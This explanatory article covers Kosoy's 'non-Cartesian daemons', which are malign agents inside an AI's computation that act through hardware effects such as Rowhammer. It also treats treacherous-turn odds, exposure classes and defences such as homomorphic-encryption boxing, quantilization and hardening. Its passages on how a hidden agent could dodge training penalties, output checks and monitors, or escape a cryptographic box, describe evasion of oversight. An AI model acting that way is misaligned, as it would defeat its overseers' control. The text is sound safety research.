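# Non-Cartesian daemons: unaligned agents that arise inside an AI's computation and act through its hardware

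## What a non-Cartesian daemon is and how it differs from a mesa-optimizer

A non-Cartesian daemon is a hypothetical unaligned agent that arises inside an AI system's computation and acts on the world through the machine that runs the system, bypassing the system's official answers or commands. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy introduced the term in 2018. Her case for taking such agents seriously is informal and built from scenarios. How to exclude them from an advanced AI remains an open problem.

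The term comes from Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that such a theory would let researchers prove that a design is aligned within a model, though they would still need to become confident that the model's assumptions hold. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. Non-Cartesian daemons are one way the assumptions behind an alignment proof could fail on a real machine.

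### The Cartesian picture and the physical computer

In most mathematical theories of agency, the agent and its environment affect each other only through the agent's observations and actions. Such theories are called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The agenda's starting point, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, is Cartesian. It considers every computable hypothesis about how observations follow from actions, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility.

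In symbols, a policy π maps the history so far to an action, and an environment μ maps the history and that action to probabilities for the next observation. Write V(π, μ) for the utility that π can expect in μ. The regret of π is its shortfall against the best policy for that environment:

Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ)

A regret bound limits this shortfall for every environment in some class. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains that the bound becomes a safety guarantee once the objective includes the things people want kept safe. But the formula doesn't include the computer, so two programs that implement the same policy have exactly the same regret, even if one finishes in a second and the other occupies a data centre for a week.

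Real programs heat chips, draw power and take time, all of which an observer can measure. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip can also flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. Outsiders can change a program too, for example by breaking into a robot's computer and rewriting its software. An agent that tried to model the whole universe would have to include its own hardware. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^80 and points out that some of them make up the AI's computer, which makes the modelling problem circular.

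A physicalist agent models itself as a program running somewhere in the physical universe, with no privileged position. Kosoy argues for this picture on grounds of simplicity: physics is elegant when a theory describes particles and fields, but very complicated when it describes the colour values of points on one person's retina. Yet a Cartesian agent measures the simplicity of its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed the physicalist picture into a mathematical theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) introduces.

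A chip's waste heat is harmless noise unless something inside the computation starts choosing its pattern. In 2018, Kosoy thought a learner could mostly leave such side effects out of its model by using hypotheses that make no prediction about some parts of the world. Her one caveat was the possibility of non-Cartesian daemons.

### Daemons, Cartesian and otherwise

Before Kosoy used the word "daemon", alignment researchers spoke of "optimization daemons", meaning optimizers that form inside a system because an outer process is optimizing hard. The usual example was evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but it produced humans, who plan for their own goals and use contraception.

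Kosoy's daemons don't have to originate that way. She defined them in 2018 as intelligent agents that an AI simulates, with some degree of fidelity, as it reasons. Their aims can make the whole system unaligned even if its designers designed the main reasoning process correctly.

A Cartesian daemon is dangerous even if the hardware does exactly what the designers' model of the software predicts, because it works by influencing the AI's official outputs, such as a forecast or a chosen action. A non-Cartesian daemon relies on the hardware behaving in ways that model doesn't account for. It might exploit a side channel, which is a physical effect of the computation that carries influence outside the intended interface. Or it might hack the AI from within by breaking an abstraction the software relies on, such as the rule that one program cannot write to another program's memory.

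A daemon that corrupts the AI's memory counts as non-Cartesian even if it does its damage through the AI's official outputs, because software running as written would never have produced those outputs. Kosoy also allowed that a single agent might use both Cartesian and non-Cartesian attacks, so strictly speaking the labels describe attacks, and "a non-Cartesian daemon" is shorthand for a daemon making a non-Cartesian attack.

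Her main example of a Cartesian daemon is the acausal attack, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A powerful agent somewhere in a large multiverse simulates a situation just like the AI's. The AI cannot tell from its observations whether it is on Earth or in the simulation, and under some conditions it will think the simulation more likely. The simulator makes events in the simulation depart from Earth's at some critical point, and the AI, expecting the departure, takes harmful actions beforehand. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" is a malign hypothesis, a candidate model of the world that predicts well for a time in order to steer the AI later. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, considers giving the AI an "atheist prior", a set of starting beliefs that excludes simulation hypotheses, but warns that this might be very difficult in practice.

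Kosoy expected the ordinary guarantees to work against Cartesian daemons. In her sketch of a defence, the AI hands control to a human adviser whenever its leading hypotheses disagree about something important. The adviser then behaves as people on Earth behave, so the AI can reject the hypothesis that it is in a simulation. She noted that the attack might still succeed if the simulator can make the malign hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Regret bounds do not help against non-Cartesian daemons, because the regret formula above counts the consequences of the AI's actions, and a daemon that works through heat or memory faults does not need the AI to act. The defences Kosoy sketched in 2018 against these daemons therefore protect the machine itself. One is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on data it cannot read. The other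 is to verify formally, on a physical model of the software and hardware, that almost nothing can leak out.

### The core and the envelope

Kosoy's later work specifies where such an agent could arise. She splits an AI into a core, which is the learning algorithm, and an envelope, which is a general-purpose computer on which the core runs programs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls AIs with this design metacognitive agents. They have an external interface for actions and observations, and an internal one for running arbitrary programs and observing their output.

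The agent is designed this way because no real agent can work out everything its beliefs imply. It has to learn facts about computations by observation, much as it learns facts about the weather. For example, the core can run a structural simulation to find out whether a bridge will stand. The results improve its planning, and Kosoy suggests that the agent could arguably also use them to improve its own learning algorithm.

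All of this depends on programs being safe to try. An agent that learns by experiment cannot learn to avoid a trap, meaning an irreversible mistake, because it would have to make the mistake to learn from it. Kosoy therefore assumes, as an approximation, that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects. She acknowledges in a footnote that this probably does not hold for all programs. Her example is code that uses a hardware exploit, and she connects this exception to what she had earlier called non-Cartesian daemons.

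A daemon is more likely to arise among the envelope's programs than in the core. Designers write the core once and can study it for as long as they like, but nobody reads the envelope's programs in advance. The core selects them while the system is running, perhaps in enormous numbers, because they look informative, and a program that is informative about a world full of planners will often contain planners. A core that consisted of a large trained network would also be opaque and could contain a daemon too.

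The core's beliefs can add to the danger. Kosoy describes a metacognitive agent that "dogmatically believes" its internal computations never have side effects, and that ends up simulating a malign agent, which escapes. A Bayesian learner holds a belief dogmatically when it gives the alternatives zero probability. Because it updates by multiplying probabilities, no evidence can raise them above zero. Such an agent could observe its own memory being corrupted and would still have to attribute the corruption to something other than its computations.

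(Readers of newer work will meet the word "core" in another sense. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "predictive core" for a language model that emits plans and tool calls, as opposed to the wrapper of prompts, memory and retry logic around it. That boundary runs between two pieces of software, and both of them run on hardware that can leak.)

### One hypothesis, two attacks

Suppose a learner forecasts a town's electricity demand using several hypotheses, each of which is a program. Every day it runs them all on its hardware and forecasts the average of their predictions, weighted by its confidence in each hypothesis. At the end of the day, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted well. One hypothesis, H, models the townspeople in such detail that it contains a planning agent with its own goals.

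Suppose first that the planner attacks through the forecast. For a year it lets H make the same correct predictions as a benign rival, so their weights stay at their starting values, say 0.6 for H and 0.4 for the rival. Then, on a day when a shortfall would cause a blackout, the rival predicts 80 megawatts and H predicts 50. The learner forecasts 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 megawatts, and the grid operator schedules too little power. The learner sharply cuts H's weight only the next morning, after the blackout.

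Now suppose the planner doesn't alter the forecast. H correctly outputs 80 on the critical day, and it has been right on every other day too. But before returning its answer, the program completes the attack by reading memory in a pattern that flips bits in the neighbouring rows, where the operating system records which programs may use the network.

Even a perfect check on the learner's predictions, one that rejects any forecast worse than the best available, would not prevent the memory attack. It would reject the biased forecast of 50 and accept the correct forecast of 80. Any such check uses only H's inputs and outputs, so it must give the same result for any two programs that return the same answers, but the harm in the memory attack depends on how the program computes its answer.

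The two attacks also differ in how much they depend on the weight the learner gives H. If that weight had been one in a million, the false forecast would have moved the announced figure by a negligible 30 watts. But a weight that small would not protect the memory, because the learner has to run H to score it, so a system can be at risk even from hypotheses it has always given very little weight.

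The example assumes that the planner can learn a lot about the hardware it runs on. An agent inside a simulated town sees only the town. To flip a useful bit, it would have to work out that it is being computed, on what kind of chip, and what is stored in the neighbouring memory rows. This is probably the least plausible part of the scenario. The best reply is that the hypotheses most useful for a learner to run are about the real world, which contains the learner's hardware, so an accurate enough model will contain clues about that hardware. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies the danger but doesn't estimate how capable a simulated agent would need to be.

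### The relation to mesa-optimization

Non-Cartesian daemons are easy to confuse with mesa-optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization", which has largely replaced "optimization daemon". Training is itself an optimization process, because it searches for a model that scores well on some objective. If that model also searches for ways to achieve an objective, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

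Kosoy treats her daemons as closely related to mesa-optimizers. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the usual definition of inner misalignment, from Hubinger and colleagues, which is the formation of malign mesa-optimizers, or learned models that are themselves malign agents. In learning theory, a hypothesis corresponds to a model, so a learner that settles on a hypothesis encoding a malign agent has the same problem. Kosoy's two examples are Christiano's acausal attack and the escaping simulation on the envelope. She calls the second a non-Cartesian daemon.

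Still, the terms answer different questions. "Mesa-optimizer" tells us how an agent came about and that it optimizes something. "Non-Cartesian" tells us by what route an agent does its harm. Every combination is possible:

| | Acts through official outputs | Acts through the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **The trained model itself** | A network behaves well in training, then pursues another goal through its answers | The same network disturbs the chips that run it |
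| **A program or hypothesis the system runs** | The planner in H biases the forecast | The planner in H corrupts memory |

The top row is mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense. The bottom row isn't necessarily, because a core may run a program once to see what it returns and then discard it. No training process selected that program for its performance, yet an agent inside it could already have acted. Many mesa-optimizers also would not be daemons, since a learned model can search for ways to achieve exactly the objective its designers intended.

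The top right cell deserves particular attention because showing that a model's answers are aligned on every input addresses only the left-hand column. It doesn't establish what the hardware was doing while the model computed those answers. Gradient descent adjusts a network according to its recorded loss, a measure of error on the training task. If a physical side effect leaves that loss unchanged, training gives no reason to expect it to appear and no pressure to remove it if it does.

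## Deciding which AI systems are exposed

On 11 November 2021, Kosoy proposed classifying AI systems by how many routes of attack each leaves open. The class depends mostly on what data a system receives and what it can output, so a reviewer can assign one without understanding the learning algorithm in detail. In a follow-up on 20 November, she added a class near the bottom and raised the existing class numbers by one, so the numbers in quotations from the original version are one lower than in the revised version.

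Each system has a potential class, which covers the attacks that its general type leaves open, and an effective class, which covers those that remain after the designers' precautions. A program that tells cats from dogs is potentially class III. Homomorphic encryption could lower its effective class, and using the program on pictures unlike those it was trained on would raise it. Kosoy describes alignment as the problem of building systems that are potentially class V, or at least IV, but effectively class 0, or failing that I or II.

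| Class | Kind of system | Kosoy's examples | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Explicitly rules out even a daemon that guesses the laws of physics without evidence | None | None |
| **I** | Gives a daemon too little to infer the universe from the system's code | None | Guessing the laws of physics |
| **II** | Receives only synthetic data unrelated to the real world | Learning Go by self-play; proving random mathematical statements | Inferring the universe from the code |
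| **III** | Has few possible labels and no shift between training and use | Telling cats from dogs | Non-Cartesian daemons |
| **IV** | Is not an agent, but has many possible labels or a shift | Imitating humans; predicting the stock market; generative language models | Cartesian and non-Cartesian daemons |
| **V** | Is an agent | Trading stocks; maximising long-term advertising revenue; defending the world against unaligned AIs | Both kinds of daemon, plus the system's own misaligned goals |

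A system can belong to a higher class than its designers intended. A bug might let real data into a class II system, or its synthetic data might reveal something about the world, as data from a video game with complicated, realistic rules would. A class IV forecaster becomes effectively class V if it can benefit from self-fulfilling prophecies, or from a wrong forecast today that makes tomorrow easier to predict. A language model that only generates text is class IV, but by Kosoy's definitions it becomes class V when it works as an agent.

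### Why few labels stop one attack but not the other

Training penalises bad outputs, so a Cartesian daemon has to avoid producing them until training ends. If the data change after release, the daemon can behave well until it notices the change and then attack. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn.

If the data don't change, it can still gamble. Suppose a daemon in a language model wants to output one particular harmful text, and does so at random with probability p on each case. Its chance of staying silent through n training cases is

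(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a daemon's chance p of acting in any one case is one in a million, its chance of never acting during 100,000 training cases is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Over 100 million uses after release, its chance of never acting is e^(−100), so it will almost certainly act at least once.

A daemon that acts less often would do even better. If p is 7 in 100 million, it gets through training unnoticed 99.3% of the time and then acts at least once with probability 99.9%. The odds are this high because uses outnumber training cases a thousand to one. If the two numbers were equal, the daemon would have at most a 25% chance of staying silent in training and then acting, whatever the value of p.

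The gamble requires an output that does serious harm the first time it appears, and a cat-and-dog classifier doesn't have one. A single mislabelled cat is an ordinary error, so a daemon would have to make many errors to achieve anything, and unless the data shifts, it cannot hold them back until after release. If it mislabelled one picture in a thousand, it would make about 100 errors in training, and its chance of making none would be roughly e^(−100). Kosoy therefore holds that class III systems do not admit Cartesian daemons.

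The number of labels is only a proxy for the harm that one wrong output can do. A system that reports whether a radar image shows incoming missiles has two labels, but one false alarm could be catastrophic, so the gamble works there as well as it does for a language model. "No shift" is also stricter than it sounds, because a date stored in the picture files could be enough to tell training from use. And a clean training record doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. A classifier that makes no errors on 100,000 representative cases has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 3,000 wrong labels in 100 million uses.

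None of this limits a non-Cartesian daemon, which could label every picture correctly and so avoid any penalty in training. It could also act before release, because the classifier already runs on real hardware during training. A reviewer who relies on testing before release could therefore be too late.

### Inferring the universe from the system's code

Kosoy at first thought that class II systems were mostly safe from attack, because nothing in their data concerns the real world. She called this inaccurate in her follow-up. A program that learns Go by self-play observes its own past moves, which depend on its source code. A malign hypothesis could infer the code from the moves and the physical universe from the code, and then make a treacherous turn. In a system with a core and an envelope, it could do this by matching past actions to the output of a particular program on the envelope.

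She considers this daemon weaker than the simulator in the acausal attack because its hypothesis would not start with an especially high probability compared with the true one, though she thinks that probability might not be negligible. She doubts that source code realistically contains enough information for the attack, but she doesn't find this entirely obvious.

The amount of information is probably not the obstacle. A Go move is a choice among at most 361 points, so it carries at most about 8.5 bits, and a 200-move game carries at most about 1,700 bits. A one-megabyte program is 8 million bits long, so fewer than 5,000 games could in principle carry all of it. In practice they would carry much less, because good moves are often predictable and some code never affects a move.

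Inferring what the universe is like from the code looks much harder, because the same program can run on any machine that implements its instructions, in any universe where such a machine is possible. Real code does contain clues, such as settings tuned to the memory of one family of processors, but these indicate the type of computer, not its surroundings.

People disagree about how far a very capable reasoner could get with so little. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* supposes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* accepts, for the sake of argument, that three images of apples might be mathematically sufficient to discover the theory of gravity, but denies that any superintelligence could make the inference. This distinction between having sufficient data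 and being able to draw the conclusion supports Kosoy's doubt, and it matters even more for an attack through hardware, which also requires knowledge of one particular machine.

Class I systems block this inference. A system can qualify if its design is too simple to reveal much, if its hypotheses cannot access past actions (including an opponent's moves in self-play), or if it has so few labels that an attack would take many errors, each quickly penalised. It must also lack direct access to its own source code. A daemon might still guess its surroundings correctly if most plausible universes are alike. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely and reserves class 0 for systems that rule it out.

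### What an attack needs

The classes tell a reviewer which routes are open, but not how likely anything is to use them. For a non-Cartesian attack to happen, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The computation contains an agent, meaning something that plans towards a goal.
2. The agent knows enough about the machine to predict the physical effects of its own computation.
3. It can control a physical effect that reaches something worth changing, such as the memory that stores access permissions.
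4. It has a reason to act, because the attack would serve its goal.

Removing any one of these four conditions prevents the attack. The conditions are not independent, however, because a system that models the world well enough to contain planners probably also models computers. Multiplying four small probabilities together would therefore underestimate the risk.

A cat-and-dog classifier probably fails most of these conditions, even though class III doesn't rule out the route. A planner inside a Go program might meet the first condition but have no reason to attack if its only goal is winning at Go.

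Large language models are harder to classify. Their training text covers a great deal about computer hardware, including published descriptions of memory attacks, so a lack of general knowledge about the machine is no longer much of an obstacle. The main obstacle is their limited control over the hardware. In a standard dense network, the chip reads the same weights in much the same order whatever the input, so the network has little control over which memory rows it disturbs. The input slightly alters the chip's power use by changing the numbers it multiplies, and the length of the answer changes the running time. Some networks send each input through only a few of their parts, which gives the input more influence over what the chip reads. A core that runs arbitrary programs on an envelope gives those programs far more control.

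Two systems in the same class of Kosoy's classification can differ greatly in exposure. The classification does not measure how far a system's data can change the sequence of operations its hardware performs, so a reviewer should assess that separately.

### Does training select for physical side effects?

A sceptic could still object that a successful memory attack requires a precise sequence of operations, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. Training that rewards only correct outputs would not favour sequences that also corrupt memory.

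This is a good argument against an attack that training would have to build step by step. It is weaker against an agent that can plan, because training may favour planning for improving the answers, and the agent can then devise the attack itself. The argument also doesn't apply to the unselected programs that a core runs once and discards.

Selection sometimes responds to physical effects. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment he first presented in 1996. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many designs and varies them, to choose the 1,800 bits that set the circuit in a 10 × 10 block of cells on a chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without the clock signal that normally coordinates a digital chip. Thompson scored every design by measuring its performance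 on the real chip, not in a simulation.

After about 3,500 rounds, the circuit did the task well. Thompson then found that he could hold many of the cells at a constant value without affecting its performance. Some of the remaining cells had no wired path to the rest of the working circuit, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. They must have influenced it by a physical route missing from the wiring diagram. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, have since built an open platform for reproducing early experiments of this kind.

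*The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, from transistors on a programmable board. Evolution produced a circuit that was, in effect, a radio receiver. It picked up radio waves from nearby computers and used them to produce its output.

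Selection can therefore exploit physics that the designers left out of their model, even when no agent understands that physics. But neither circuit planned anything or had goals of its own, and the unintended effects helped the circuits do the tasks that the experimenters had set. A daemon would need an effect that served some other goal, and selection would favour such an effect only if it also raised the score.

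The experiments' findings also apply poorly to gradient descent, which calculates its updates from a mathematical description of the network that doesn't include heat or neighbouring memory rows. They apply better to a system whose score is a physical measurement, such as one that learns to write fast programs from their running times on a real chip. An unmodelled effect that improves the measurement also improves the system's score.

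### Looking for a real case

There appears to be no published case of a non-Cartesian daemon in an AI system. When an AI agent does something unintended through the ordinary actions available to it, such as working around a restriction on a website instead of stopping, the incident is not evidence of an attack through hardware.

A less clear-cut case would be a model that wrote a program to flip bits in memory and ran it with an ordinary coding tool. The harm would come through the hardware, but the command to run the program would be an official output, which a monitor could read and block. A non-Cartesian daemon in the full sense would cause the same bit flips merely by being computed, without any command that a monitor could block.

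The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because most safety tests examine a system's outputs. Finding a hardware attack would require records of memory errors, power use and timing, matched to what the system was computing. Memory chips also fail for ordinary reasons, so a single flipped bit would prove little. An investigator would need to find faults that recurred with particular inputs, then check whether they reappeared on a second machine. Even that would not establish that an agent was responsible, since an unlucky pattern of memory access can also cause repeatable faults.

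## Sealing the computation and limiting what is run

In April 2022, Kosoy named two general defences against non-Cartesian daemons. The first, homomorphic encryption, lets a daemon run but takes away its control over the hardware. The second, quantilization of envelope actions, makes the system unlikely to run a daemon. The core picks programs at random from the better part of a trusted set, instead of always running the one that looks best. Engineers can also harden the machine, and Kosoy has written about what that would have to achieve.

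### Computing on data the machine cannot read

A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with them. Bruce Schneier's *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* (2009) gives the example of AES, a standard cipher. Doubling an AES-encrypted number and then decrypting the result produces gibberish. In a homomorphic scheme, arithmetic on encrypted numbers gives the right answer once the result is decrypted.

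A toy scheme shows how. The key is a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the key holder adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number, called the noise:

1 → 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714

0 → 4 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 408

To decrypt a number, the key holder divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0, so 714 (remainder 7) decrypts to 1 and 408 (remainder 4) to 0.

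A machine without the key can still calculate with the two numbers. If it adds them, it gets 1,122, which leaves remainder 11 and so decrypts to 1. This shows the key holder that the two bits differ. If it multiplies them, it gets 291,312, which leaves remainder 28 and so decrypts to 0. This shows that the bits are not both 1. With addition, multiplication and the constant 1, a machine can carry out any program that runs for a fixed number of steps.

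Each multiplication increases the noise. The remainders 7 and 4 multiplied to 28, and after a few more multiplications the true remainder would pass 101 and the answer would be wrong. Craig Gentry solved this in 2009 with bootstrapping, in which the machine runs the decryption procedure using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, and the machine never holds the unencrypted key. Real schemes also use keys far too large to guess.

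To confine an AI, its developers encrypt its code and data and give them to a machine that runs an ordinary, readable interpreter. Suppose the AI contains the planner from hypothesis H, which wanted to corrupt memory while forecasting a town's electricity demand. The planner's decisions would normally change what the chip does next, but under encryption the chip works through a fixed list of operations whatever the planner decides. It has to run every branch, because the encryption hides which ones the program takes, and it can't stop early, because the encryption also hides when the program has finished. The planner therefore can't influence the running time or the order of memory accesses. It does affect the numbers in memory, but the encryption scrambles them with a key and random noise that the planner doesn't know.

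Paul Christiano gave a more general argument in 2010, when he proposed confining a possibly hostile AI in this way. If a feasible test could tell the effects of running the encrypted AI from those of running an encrypted harmless program of the same length, it could also distinguish two encrypted messages without the key, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. So if the scheme is secure and the key is well isolated from the machine, running the encrypted AI has no effect on the world that such a test could distinguish from the harmless program's. This argument is closer to a proof than any other proposed defense against non-Cartesian daemons, but it depends on both conditions.

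Christiano wanted the confined AI to design a friendly one. The AI would write the design in encrypted form, and the operators would then destroy the AI. An automatic test, also run under encryption, would check whether the design was certifiably friendly, and the operators would decrypt only the one-bit verdict. If the design passed, they would run it under encryption too and decrypt only its output. *FHE can't save us*, an essay that argues against such schemes, describes a broader version in which developers encrypt all training and evaluation. They decrypt the model only if it meets safety criteria fixed in advance, and otherwise delete it.

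### What encryption leaves open

Decryption gives the AI back some control, because the AI chose the output that now sits decrypted on an ordinary machine. Encryption does not stop a Cartesian daemon. For example, the planner in H can still forecast 50 megawatts instead of 80. To address this, Christiano proposed releasing only outputs that pass an automatic check. This works best when a problem has a single correct answer, since otherwise the AI can exert influence by choosing among the correct ones.

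No one knows how much output is too much. Lysandre Terrisse's *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* sets out a plan for a box of this kind. In the discussion of that plan, Terrisse considers an output of 65,536 bits, or 8,192 characters of plain text, and thinks it more than enough to persuade someone to let a superintelligence out. Terrisse expects that even 256 bits would be too many.

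In a system with a core and an envelope, developers also have to decide whether to encrypt the core as well as the envelope. If they encrypt only the envelope, someone must decrypt every result before the core can read it, and each decryption gives a daemon another chance to mislead the core. Encrypting both removes these intermediate decryptions, but everything then runs at the slower speed of encrypted computation.

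Whoever holds the decryption key can read or release the AI, and *FHE can't save us* warns that this could concentrate power as dangerously as a misaligned AI would. The essay proposes splitting the key among several parties, who would run the computation jointly and could decrypt anything only if some minimum number of them agreed. It estimates that this would multiply the computing resources needed by roughly another 100 or more. Splitting the key doesn't remove the physical risk. Christiano pointed out that calculations involving the key give off radiation, and a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from it.

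Even without the extra parties, the slowdown is severe. *FHE can't save us* puts it at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, so a computation that now takes a day would take between about three and 2,700 years. These are estimates for encrypted arithmetic in general, not measurements of a complete AI system. The essay also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, against nanoseconds normally. That is a slowdown of billions of times, which is hard to reconcile with the first range. Part of the gap may come from packing. Many schemes put thousands of values into one encrypted object and process them together, which reduces the average time per value but doesn't shorten a chain of calculations that each depend on the last.

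The essay's formula, in which the computation required doubles with every additional sequential step, looks too pessimistic, because with bootstrapping it grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. According to the essay, specialised chips might eventually reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but only after several breakthroughs.

It also says that homomorphic encryption isn't commercially viable for any application, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's use of it. *It's Not Witchcraft It's Maths* (Birch, 2025) describes how an iPhone encrypts a query, Apple's server computes an encrypted answer without having the key, and the phone decrypts it. But answering a short query takes far less computation than running an advanced AI, let alone training one.

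Terrisse hopes to avoid the computational overhead and the unproven assumptions with Min Liang's scheme for quantum computers, which offers perfect secrecy and slows programs down by at most a factor of three. But in Liang's fully homomorphic scheme, the operations on the encrypted data depend on the secret key, so the key cannot be kept away from the process that runs the AI. Even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that the finished box was secure, Terrisse would put the chance of a superintelligence finding a flaw at about 95%. That number is a personal guess, but the reason for it is sound, since a proof about a cryptographic scheme doesn't cover mistakes in building it.

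### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the most efficient homomorphic schemes also rely on lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the attack weakens them too.

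The attack on HAWK doesn't directly weaken homomorphic encryption, because the underlying problems differ. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding the transformation that turns one lattice into another. The main homomorphic schemes depend on the difficulty of "learning with errors", which means recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Matthew Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes that the attack doesn't even carry over to Falcon, a signature scheme related to HAWK, because Falcon rests on another hard problem. The attack still takes exponential time. It roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits, and doubling the key size could in theory make up for that. A similar attack on learning with errors would make homomorphic encryption even slower, but not useless.

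In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve certain lattice problems efficiently, including some cases of learning with errors. If it had worked, it would have threatened the security of some homomorphic encryption schemes. Chen soon reported a bug with no known fix.

The HAWK result gives an indirect reason for caution. According to Green, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, and too few people have studied lattice problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. An AI capable enough to need confining might be better at cryptanalysis than the people who designed its confinement.

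A weakness in the encryption would probably matter less for confining a daemon than for keeping data secret. A daemon could flip a chosen bit only if the chip's faults depended on the hidden data in some simple physical way. An attack that takes a large computer weeks of calculation doesn't create such a dependence, because memory cells don't carry out that calculation. The danger would come from an accomplice outside the sealed computation, such as another AI, that could copy the encrypted data and decode a message in it.

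### Quantilization and its bound

Quantilization needs far less computing power. It starts from a trusted baseline, a probability distribution over the programs that the core might run. Let e be the probability that a program drawn from the baseline does harm when it runs. The agent scores the programs by how useful they look, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their baseline probabilities.

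Each program it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others drop to zero. So

P(harm) = P(a baseline program is harmful and in the best fraction) / q ≤ e/q

The two sides of the bound are equal when every harmful program scores well enough to be in the best fraction, so the bound holds even if daemons are very good at looking useful. An agent that always ran the top-scoring program would have no such protection, because it would run a harmful program whenever one scored highest.

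Suppose that e is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁴, so the agent draws from the best ten-thousandth of the baseline. The probability of harm is then at most 10⁻⁸ per run. Over a million runs, the total probability is at most 1%, whether or not the runs are independent, provided e holds for each run. At 100 million runs the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk, and an envelope might run far more programs than that. To keep the total risk to at most 1% over a trillion runs with the same q, e would have to be 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

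Scoring the programs by running them also carries risk, because every run gives a daemon a chance to act. Suppose the agent draws 10,000 programs from the baseline, tries each once and keeps the best. The chance that any of them does harm is at most 10,000 × 10⁻¹², which is again 10⁻⁸. If it tries a million programs instead, the bound is a hundred times higher. A predictor that scores programs without running them would avoid this, but it would be another learned system and could have a daemon of its own.

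The hardest part is finding a trustworthy baseline. Testing cannot establish a harm rate of 10⁻¹², because that would take about three trillion harmless runs. Trust in the baseline would instead have to rest on an argument about what its programs can do.

Random code is one candidate for the baseline. If every program that contains a daemon needs at least 40 particular bits, coin flips will produce any given set of those bits at most about once in a trillion tries. But random code is hardly ever useful. Picking the best of 10,000 random programs improves the odds only as much as about 13 lucky coin flips, which is not enough to produce software that tests whether a bridge will stand. Short programs aren't automatically safe, because a very short program can run every other program in turn, so the baseline would also need a strict limit on running time.

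Programs that people have already written are much more useful, but if one in a billion were harmful, e would increase to 10⁻⁹ and the bound per run to 10⁻⁵. A learned model that imitates human programmers could supply new programs, but it is itself a class IV system, so the designers would have to trust it before they could trust its programs.

### Hardening and the relative difficulty assumption

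In a comment of 9 December 2021, Kosoy described the "relative difficulty assumption" that the intended solution to a task is easier to find than any attack. If that is true, a search can be strong enough to solve the task and still too weak to find an attack. Hardening the system makes attacks more difficult to find, which makes the assumption more likely to hold.

The quantilization bound gives one way to quantify this. Suppose that one baseline program in 10,000 solves the task and one in a trillion does harm. Setting q to 10⁻⁴ lets the agent find a solution with a harm risk of at most 10⁻⁸ per run. If the task is much harder and only one baseline program in ten billion solves it, q has to fall to 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the bound on harm to 1% per run. Hardening that is adequate for current tasks may therefore be inadequate for harder tasks in the future.

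Kosoy acknowledged in the same comment that hardening the intermediate computation against non-Cartesian daemons is a big "if". One reason to agree is that the core only has to come across a program containing a capable planner, which can then devise the attack itself. The planner therefore has to be hard to find, and improving the hardware doesn't make planners any rarer.

Hardening can still deny the planner a usable route. Engineers can write software whose running time and memory use don't depend on the data it processes, which gives part of the protection of homomorphic encryption with much less computation. They can use memory that detects and corrects errors, put untrusted programs on separate machines from the records that control access, and shield the hardware. They can also release results at fixed intervals, so that the timing carries no information. Most of these techniques come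 from ordinary computer security, where the usual aim is to stop an outsider from reading a secret. A daemon wants to affect things outside its own computation, often with no outside recipient, so designers have to protect the machine's memory and controls as carefully as they protect secrets.

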